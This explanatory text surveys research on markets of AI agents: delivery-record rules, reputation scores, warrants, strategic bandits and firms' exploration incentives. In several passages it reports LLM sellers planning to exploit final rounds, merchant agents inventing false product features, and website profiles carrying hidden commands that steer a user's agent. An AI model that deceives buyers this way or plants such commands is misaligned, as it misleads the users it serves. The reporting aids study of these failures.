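| Adaptive profiles with Credit | 52.06 | 6.36 |
| Adaptive profiles with DEC (both) | 52.80 | 7.34 |

DEC raised quality above its level with fixed profiles and let the adaptive websites keep about 90% of their extra exposure. The 90 unchanged websites had lost 801 top-five places to rewriting. DEC returned only 151 of these places, but that restored 94% of the websites' lost contribution to quality.

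DEC also changes what the content agents learn, without giving them any new instructions. In a simplified version of Guo and colleagues' analysis, a website's evidence for advertising a topic is

(times chosen and cited) − γ × (times chosen and not cited)

where γ sets how much a failure counts. Suppose a website has failed twice on gardening and never succeeded, so its evidence for gardening is −2γ. Withhold stops sending it gardening requests, and that figure stays where it is. If the website then earns three citations on recycling, the gap between the two topics grows by 3. With room for only eight topics, its content agent has a reason to drop gardening.

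The profiles became more accurate. By the end of the run, the share of advertised topics with no past delivery to support them was 43.8% lower than in the market without DEC. To separate the effect of the profiles from that of the rule itself, the researchers gave the same selecting agent only the profiles from each market, with no delivery notes. Quality was 2.47 points higher with the profiles written under DEC.

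DEC's improvement over fixed profiles is less certain than its improvement over adaptive ones. Part of it may come from the extra information, since the user's agent in the fixed market had no delivery records. Without the eight-topic limit, DEC still beat the market without it, but it scored 51.21, below the 51.91 for fixed profiles. In a 30-day test where content agents could also rewrite their documents, DEC scored 51.97, compared with 50.94 for a market without it and 52.61 for one where nothing changed.

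The relevance grades also don't measure whether a document is true, so a website that supplies relevant but false information could build a good delivery record.

DEC needs one organisation that can see deliveries across the whole market. If rival companies supplied the users' agents, each company would hold only part of the record, and a website could fail with one company's users while having no recorded failures with another's. A single provider running all 100 websites could search their documents directly and ignore the profiles, but it could recreate the problem within its own system if it rewarded its agents for being chosen.

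### Why a good record predicts less

An agent choosing among peers of fixed ability can rely more on its estimates as results accumulate. But a seller may behave differently once it no longer needs to build a good record, and a plain average is slow to reveal the change. After 100 good deliveries, a seller can make 25 worthless ones before its success rate falls below 80%. A buyer that counts only the last ten deliveries would see the rate fall below 80% after three bad ones, but an honest seller that fails 10% of the time also has three or more failures in about 7% of runs of ten.

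The buyer therefore has to keep testing both its current supplier, which may have gotten worse, and the suppliers it rejected, which may have improved. DEC allows for this by clearing a website's failures on a topic after 45 active days without an opportunity there.

Continued exploration is still not enough if sellers understand how the buyer explores. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a buyer that repeatedly picks one of several sellers. The chosen seller produces something of value and decides how much of it to pass on to the buyer. Suppose one seller produces 1 each round and the other 0.8, and the buyer uses a standard bandit algorithm. If the sellers compete, the better one passes on slightly more than 0.8, gets nearly all the business and keeps about 0.2 a round. If both pass on nothing, the buyer gets nothing and its algorithm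 picks them about equally often. The better seller then keeps an average of about 0.5 a round and the other about 0.4, so both earn more than they would by competing.

Both options paid nothing, so the algorithm has zero regret and meets its own standard. Braverman and colleagues prove that every algorithm with low regret against arbitrary changes in payoffs is vulnerable to this kind of collusion in some markets.

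The proposed remedy resembles an auction. The buyer asks each seller how much it produces on average and rewards accurate answers. It then buys only from the best seller, on condition that the seller passes on as much as the second-best one could produce. If the seller falls short, the buyer never returns to it. In the example, the buyer gets about 0.8 a round. No rule can guarantee the buyer more than the second-best seller's output.

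But the method does all its learning at the start, so it fails if the sellers' abilities change. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) studies a related version in which a seller can never pass on more than it has just received, and the buyer can pay a bonus at the end for honesty.

### Reputation scores

Ordinary markets have the same problem and rely on reputation, audits and competition to keep sellers honest. In WildRegistry, a simple reputation score made the problem worse. The table shows selection quality in the 30-day comparison, where fixed profiles scored 52.61.

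| What the user's agent had besides the adaptive profiles | Selection quality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.01 |
| One overall score per website | 41.95 |
| A score based on similar past requests | 49.17 |
| Records of similar past requests | 52.23 |
| DEC | 53.27 |

A single score can't show that a website is reliable on medicine but useless on golf. Scores based on similar requests did better than a single score, but worse than no scores. Records helped when they were linked to the specific need a website had met.

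Reputation also does less to restrain a seller who is about to leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which GPT-4o ran all the buyers and sellers. When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, every answer included a plan to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt the seller. Human sellers do this too. In an eBay study cited in the paper, negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

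Platforms can also base reputation on complaints, but some satisfied customers complain by mistake. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty that starts only when complaints exceed a threshold and then grows with the excess. It is harsher for highly rated sellers because buyers are less likely to question them. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty with no threshold.

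The threshold leaves room for some lying. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain and the platform ignores complaint rates up to 7.5%. If 30% of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead a share f of its buyers without penalty as long as

0.3 × f + 0.05 × (1 − f) ≤ 0.075

which allows f up to 10%. If only 10% of misled buyers complain, f can reach 50%. At 7.5%, the seller can mislead everyone.

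The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest merchants' sales, and on its own it hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when their software also reminded them, after each loss of reputation, to reconsider their behavior. When the software kept this reminder for the rest of the run, false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A company that supplies both the marketplace and the merchants could install such a reminder. A company whose marketplace uses merchants from other providers can only impose the penalty and hope that those providers make their agents respond to it.

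### Audits and competition

Some checks work before any sale. Guo and colleagues tested profiles with hidden commands telling the user's agent to select the website. Without a defence, these profiles got 2.38 times as much exposure as ordinary rewriting and lowered quality by another 6 points. A language model that screened profiles at registration kept the ones with hidden commands out of the market. The screening was not designed to catch ordinary false claims, which look the same as true ones until someone checks them.

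A seller can also stake money on a claim. In Lei and colleagues' market, honest sales of high-quality goods earned the seller $4, while selling low-quality goods as high-quality earned $6. In one version, sellers could attach a warrant by depositing $8, which they lost if a buyer challenged the claim and it turned out to be false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability c, lying earns

6 − 8c

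which is less than the honest $4 once c exceeds 25%.

Sales of misdescribed goods fell from 45.8 per run with reputation alone to 14.0 with warrants, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains almost doubled. When the researchers told sellers that a price war was under way, warrants reduced misdescribed sales only from 9.8 to 8.0 per run, although buyers and sellers both still gained more with warrants than without. Each result comes from only five runs, which varied widely. In all the tests where sellers could message each other, misdescribed sales under reputation alone were much lower, between 7 and 10 per run, so the amount of deception depends heavily on the set-up.

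In the Michigan simulation, competition rewarded good sellers once buyers remembered who had supplied what. But Yang and colleagues found that competition encouraged false claims in a market where merchants wrote their own product listings. Merchants with distinctive products invented almost no features, while those selling nearly the same goods as their rivals invented many. Even when merchants were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false. Language models acting as buyers preferred a listing with invented features at least 80% of the time, so an honest merchant would have lost sales.

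Warrants and complaints both depend on someone finding out what the buyer received. That is easy when a product is made of the wrong material, but harder when the product is advice. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examines markets for expert services, where buyers hire sellers for their superior knowledge, which also lets the sellers cheat. A buyer's agent that pays for a medical opinion or a forecast may need a second expert to audit the first, and the second may also be a seller with a reason to mislead the buyer.

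## Two firms that learn only from the users they win

A provider partly decides how much its agent explores. To improve the agent, the provider has to let it try unproven options on real users, some of whom will get worse service than a cautious rival would have given them. Mansour, Slivkins and Wu (2017) asked in *Competing bandits* whether competition makes firms more or less willing to do this. In *Competing Bandits*, Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) added simulations to the theory.

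In this model, two firms face the same bandit problem, a set of options with unknown success rates. Users arrive one at a time and each chooses a firm. That firm picks an option for the user, and only that firm learns whether it worked. Each firm commits to a learning algorithm before the first user arrives and wants to attract as many users as possible. The firms don't compete on price.

### How a better plan can attract nobody

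Suppose two shopping assistants can each order from supplier A, which satisfies 60% of users, or from supplier B, which nobody has tried. There is a one-in-three chance that B satisfies 90% of users, and otherwise it satisfies 30%. An order from B therefore has an expected success rate of

1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 30% = 50%

One firm is greedy, which means that it always picks whatever looks best on the evidence it has, so it always uses A. The other firm explores. It uses B for its first 20 users, which is enough to tell almost for certain whether B is good, and then keeps the better supplier. After the trial, its expected success rate is

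1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 60% = 70%

If each firm had 100 users of its own, the exploring firm would satisfy 66 of them on average and the greedy firm 60.

If users can choose between the firms, knowing both firms' plans but nobody's results, the first user compares 60% with 50% and picks the greedy firm. Every later user faces the same choice, because the exploring firm still hasn't served anyone. The exploring firm never gets the 20 users it needs, and everyone gets a 60% success rate.

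Aridor and colleagues prove that this happens generally when users always pick the firm with the higher expected quality. If one firm is greedy and the other ever departs from the greedy choice, every user from then on picks the greedy firm, so both firms choose to be greedy. Users' habits can make matters worse. If users who see no difference between the firms always pick the same one, perhaps because its assistant came with their phone, that firm can keep everyone without learning anything.

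### Users who choose less strictly

The exploring firm can recover if some users don't compare the firms. Suppose one user in five picks a firm at random. The exploring firm then gets one user in ten whatever it offers, so it completes its trial after about 200 users have arrived. From then on it offers 70%, and it wins everyone except the half of the random users who go to its rival. After T users in total, it has served about

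20 + 0.9 × (T − 200)

The exploring firm has served more than half of all users once T passes 400. After 1,000 users, it has served 740, and the two firms together have satisfied about 670, compared with 600 if both had been greedy. In a market of only 300 users, exploring would have been a mistake for the firm.

Aridor and colleagues prove that when some users choose a firm at random, a firm whose algorithm learns sufficiently faster than its rival's eventually wins all the users who compare the two. But a rival can beat almost any exploring algorithm by copying it and making the greedy choice a little more often. In the example, a copy that used A for a tenth of its trial users would offer 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 60% = 51% during the trial, enough to win every user who compares it with the original's 50%. If firms can make such small changes freely, there is usually no pair of algorithms that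 both firms would be content to keep.

A firm needs less of an advantage when a slightly better service attracts only slightly more users. At the extreme, users choose at random, so each firm gets half of them whatever it does and gains nothing by improving. Firms in this model therefore have the strongest reason to explore when competition is moderate.

### Simulated users who follow reputations

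In the simulations, users see only a reputation score for each firm, the average result of its last 100 users, and pick the firm with the higher score. A firm that explores may get a few bad results, which lower its score. Users then go to its rival, which keeps learning from them, while the firm that lost them gets no new results that could raise its score. Aridor and colleagues call this a "death spiral".

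One firm used a greedy algorithm and the other used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each option from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. Thompson sampling therefore tries uncertain options often at first and less often later. The firms had ten options. Each first served some warm-up users without competition, and then the two competed for 2,000 users. The table gives the share of users won by the firm with Thompson sampling.

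| Success rates of the ten options | 20 warm-up users | 250 warm-up users | 500 warm-up users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often close to 0% or 100% | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly from 25% to 75% | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One at 70%, the rest at 50% | 68% | 62% | 65% |

Thompson sampling gives better results than the greedy algorithm in all three problems when it runs long enough without a competitor. When the two competed after only 20 warm-up users, Thompson sampling lost in two of the three. In the problem with extreme success rates, every user went to the same firm almost from the start in at least half of the runs. Exploration did well from the start in the problem where nine options work 50% of the time, probably because trying even the worst option there does a firm little harm.

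Users who chose at random helped here too, but slowly. When 10% of users did so in the problem with extreme success rates, Thompson sampling's share was 43% over 2,000 users and 76% over 10,000. Without them, it stayed at about 30%.

### What a head start does

A firm that enters the market first can explore while its users have no other firm to choose. When one firm had 200 users before its rival arrived, Thompson sampling was its best choice. In the problem with extreme success rates, a greedy newcomer won 12% of later users against an incumbent using Thompson sampling, compared with 30% against a greedy incumbent. The newcomer's best choice was to be greedy, because it had to match the incumbent's reputation immediately.

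The incumbent's head start gives it both a reputation and data, and Aridor and colleagues tested the effect of each separately. Against an incumbent using Thompson sampling, the greedy newcomer got 34% of users if the incumbent kept only its reputation and 15% if it kept only its data. The data mattered more because Thompson sampling had let the incumbent learn during its head start which options were best.

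Users also did best when one firm had a head start, with results close to those under a single firm that served everyone with Thompson sampling. When the two firms entered together and both chose to be greedy, users did about as well as with a single greedy firm. Adding more greedy firms did not help users and sometimes left them slightly worse off, even though one might expect several firms to be less likely to all get stuck on a bad option.

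The comparison with monopoly depends on the assumption that a monopolist picks the greedy algorithm because it is the easiest to run and users can't leave. Aridor and colleagues make this assumption but point out that a monopolist would choose the best algorithm if it cared about its users' results, and would then learn faster than two firms splitting the market.

Other assumptions also favour the greedy firm. Firms never see their rival's results or adjust their algorithms to the competition, and each user thinks only about the current visit. A user who expects to stay for years might accept a few bad recommendations in return for better ones later. Firms also can't offer early users a discount. In the shopping example, if a satisfactory order is worth $10 to a user, a trial order is worth $1 less than an order from the greedy firm. A discount of slightly more than $1 would attract the 20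 trial users for just over $20 in total, unless the greedy firm cut its price too.

### Learning only about one's own users

A firm that keeps its users can still suffer from having no data on other firms' users. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) study firms whose users differ, so a prediction that suits one group may be wrong for another. Users sometimes follow a fixed loyalty and sometimes pick the firm that predicts best for them. Each firm improves its predictions for the users it has, which makes it less attractive to everyone else, so it never gets the data it needs to serve them. Narang and colleagues prove that when users follow their loyalties at least half the time, a firm can end up with arbitrarily bad predictions for the whole population, even if one model could have served everyone well.

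The proposed remedy is for the firm to query its rivals' models and learn from the answers, as developers do when they train one language model on another's outputs. In a test with census records, five simulated firms learned to predict whether people had jobs. One firm's accuracy across the whole population rose from about 60% to 78% when it learned from its rivals' answers as well as its own users. That was about one percentage point below the accuracy of a model trained on everyone's records. In a related test, 50 questions produced most of the gain.

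The firm in these tests knew which rival each kind of person preferred, so it could ask the rival with the most relevant experience. The method still helped when some questions went to the wrong rival. However, a rival that gets nothing in return has a reason to block the questions or charge for them.

### When everyone can see the results

If the results of every experiment were public, a firm could learn without users of its own, but it would have a reason to wait for someone else to experiment. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) analyses this problem for several agents that face the same choice and can learn from each other's trials.

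Suppose two delivery agents from different providers use a courier that earns each of them 10 a day. A new courier, large enough to serve both, would earn each agent 20 a day if it is good and nothing if it is bad. The chance that it is good is 20%, and a one-day trial by either agent would show both of them which it is. The agent that runs the trial can expect to lose

10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6

If two days remain after the trial, the result is worth 0.2 × (20 − 10) × 2 = 4 to each agent, so neither will spend 6 on the trial. A provider that owned both agents would count both gains, 8 in total, and have one of them run the trial.

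If five days remain, the result is worth 10 to each agent, which is more than the trial costs. The agents may still not run the trial. The table shows the first agent's expected gain.

| | Second agent tries | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent tries | 4 | 4 |
| First agent waits | 10 | 0 |

Each agent would rather wait while the other tries. Suppose the trial is possible only today, and each agent tries with probability q. Waiting gains an agent 10 × q on average, and trying gains it 10 − 6 = 4. Neither agent can do better by changing its behaviour when these are equal, so q = 0.4. Nobody runs the trial 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, and sometimes both agents run it when one trial would be enough. Together they gain 8 on average. A single owner of both agents would always have exactly one run the trial, and would gain 10 + 10 − 6 = 14.

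### How long to keep trying

Real trials seldom show within a day whether an option is good. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies a risky option that produces successes at random times if it is good and never if it is bad. All the agents see every result. A single success proves that the option is good, and every day without one makes it less likely that the option is good.

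Let s be the average payoff of the safe option and g that of a good risky one. Let μ be the agents' discount rate divided by the rate at which a good option produces successes, so a high μ means that agents are impatient or news is slow. If N agents have one owner, they should keep trying the risky option until the probability that it is good falls to

μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

With s = 10, g = 20 and μ = 1, one agent on its own should stop at 10/30, or 33%. Two agents with one owner should continue until 10/40, or 25%, and ten until about 8%. An agent that cared only about its immediate payoff would already stop at 50%.

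The threshold falls as N rises because a success benefits every agent the owner has. In the equilibrium where separately owned agents all behave alike, they stop at 33% no matter how many there are. They also slow down before that point, because each experiments less than it could and leaves the rest to the others.

Giving up earlier means missing more good options. Suppose an option starts with a 50% probability of being good. The separately owned agents give up when that probability falls to 33%, which means the odds against the option have doubled from even to 2 to 1. Because a bad option never succeeds, the odds reach 2 to 1 when a good option would have had a 50% chance of producing no success so far. The separately owned agents therefore abandon a good option half the time. One owner of two agents continues until the odds are 3 to 1 and abandons a good option only a third of the time.

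Agents can do better by taking turns. Keller and colleagues show that agents learn faster when they share the burden of experimenting more equally. If they alternate in smaller and smaller steps, they can do almost as much experimenting as one owner would want, but they still do it too slowly. The problem remains when the agents differ in skill. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) finds that when one of two agents is better at testing the risky option, the total amount of experimentation is the same in every equilibrium of this type, and only its expected speed varies.

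### Sharing data and paying for trials

Sharing data between firms would end the incumbent's data advantage, but it would also let each firm wait for the other to experiment. If the exploring assistant had to publish its trial results, the greedy firm could switch to supplier B as soon as the trial succeeded, without losing any users.

*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) compares the two arrangements in a model where users choose a platform once and stay. With separate data, a user considering a rival has to compare the incumbent's algorithm, which learns from everyone, with the rival's, which would learn from that user alone. If the incumbent's algorithm satisfies 65% of users and the rival's, though better with equal data, would satisfy only 62% with one user's data, nobody chooses the rival. Users can end up with anything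 from the best service possible with one user's data to the best possible with everyone's.

When platforms share data, one with a worse algorithm can no longer keep its users just because of the data it holds. But each user now wants a platform that leaves the experimenting to the other platform's users, so both platforms explore too little. In an example with one safe and one risky option, the outcome with shared data was better than the worst outcome with separate data but worse than the best. Whether sharing helps therefore depends on how badly the market was working before.

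Even a single company can reward free-riding by accident. Companies often compare two recommendation algorithms by giving each to half of their users while both learn from everyone's data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that a greedy algorithm can look better than an exploring one in such a test because it uses the other's experiments without bearing the losses of running them. Its regret stays below a fixed limit during the test but grows in proportion to time once it runs alone. A company that trusts the test may therefore discard the exploring algorithm. Owning both algorithms doesn't prevent free-riding unless the company also credits each one with the information it provides.

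Separate owners can pay each other for experiments instead. In the courier example with two days left, the agent that runs the trial loses 6 and gains 4, so any payment from the other agent between 2 and 4 leaves both better off. *Strategic communication in exponential bandit problems* (Marlats and Ménager, 2011) considers versions in which agents pay to exchange, buy or give information about their experiments. The buyer still has to trust the reported result.

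An outside body could also subsidise the trial. A subsidy of just over 2 would persuade one agent to run it, and the two agents together would gain 8 from the result. This could suit drug trials, Keller and colleagues' example, because many health authorities benefit when one of them tests a new treatment. Where firms compete for users, the outside body could pay some users to try a newcomer, and those users would then provide data much as the random users do.

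### When rivals explore more

Secrecy can increase exploration while making the results less useful. Agents that can't see each other's results gain nothing by waiting for others to experiment. Suppose two agents in Keller and colleagues' example each test the risky option alone and stop when their estimate of the chance that it's good falls to 33%. If the option is good, each agent finds it 50% of the time, and at least one finds it 75% of the time, compared with 67% for two agents with one owner. The separate agents do about 26% more experimenting in total before giving up. But a success helps only the agent that had it, so each agent benefits from a good option only 50% of the time, compared with 67% under one owner.

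Public results can also encourage an agent to experiment. Bolton and Harris found that an agent may try more now if promising results would lead others to experiment later, since it would learn from their trials too. This doesn't happen in Keller and colleagues' 2005 model, where the first success leaves nothing more to learn. In Keller and Rady's 2010 model, even a bad option sometimes succeeds, so one success doesn't settle the question. The presence of others then keeps at least one agent experimenting past the point where a lone agent would stop. The effect disappears in *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), where later rewards count as much as early ones, and each agent experiments the same amount or less as the group grows.

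Most of these results assume that agents respond only to the current evidence about the risky option. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) shows that agents can do better if they also respond to each other's past behaviour, for example by stopping their own experiments when another agent stops. Two providers could adopt such a rule without sharing an owner, but each would need to see whether the other was experimenting.

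Competition can make exploration more valuable to whoever runs the market. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) examined data from an advertising platform that has to learn how often users respond to a new advertiser. The platform earned the most when it explored substantially more than learning alone would justify. Generous estimates of their response rates placed new advertisers just behind the established winner, which then faced stronger competition in the auction.

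### Evidence from real systems

None of these studies tests the models on deployed AI agents. The advertising data come from a real platform, but they concern competing bidders, not rival firms that lose data when they lose users. A field experiment by Li and colleagues on a large recommendation system comes closer to the problem of shared results. When one algorithm began recommending newer content to its users, the users of an unchanged algorithm also started to consume more of it, because both algorithms learned from the same data. One algorithm's experiments can therefore affect another in practice, but both algorithms belonged to the same system, and the experiment did not test whether separate owners would wait for each other to experiment.

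Researchers have begun to put language models in such situations. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes a game in which each agent can take a safe reward of 10 or try another option that nets 16, a reward of 24 minus 8 for trying it. The instructions don't reveal the option's value and the agents cannot talk, but any agent that sees the result of another's trial learns the value. The game simulates free-riding on visible experiments, so it doesn't test the death spiral, which depends on providers losing users.

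A test of the death spiral would need records of how much rival providers' agents explored, which users the providers then lost, and how their agents improved afterwards. Unlike the firms in Aridor and colleagues' model, providers of AI agents can change their prices, pay testers before a release, or learn from public data. The model fits best where an agent can learn facts, such as which merchants deliver on time, only from its own users' results.
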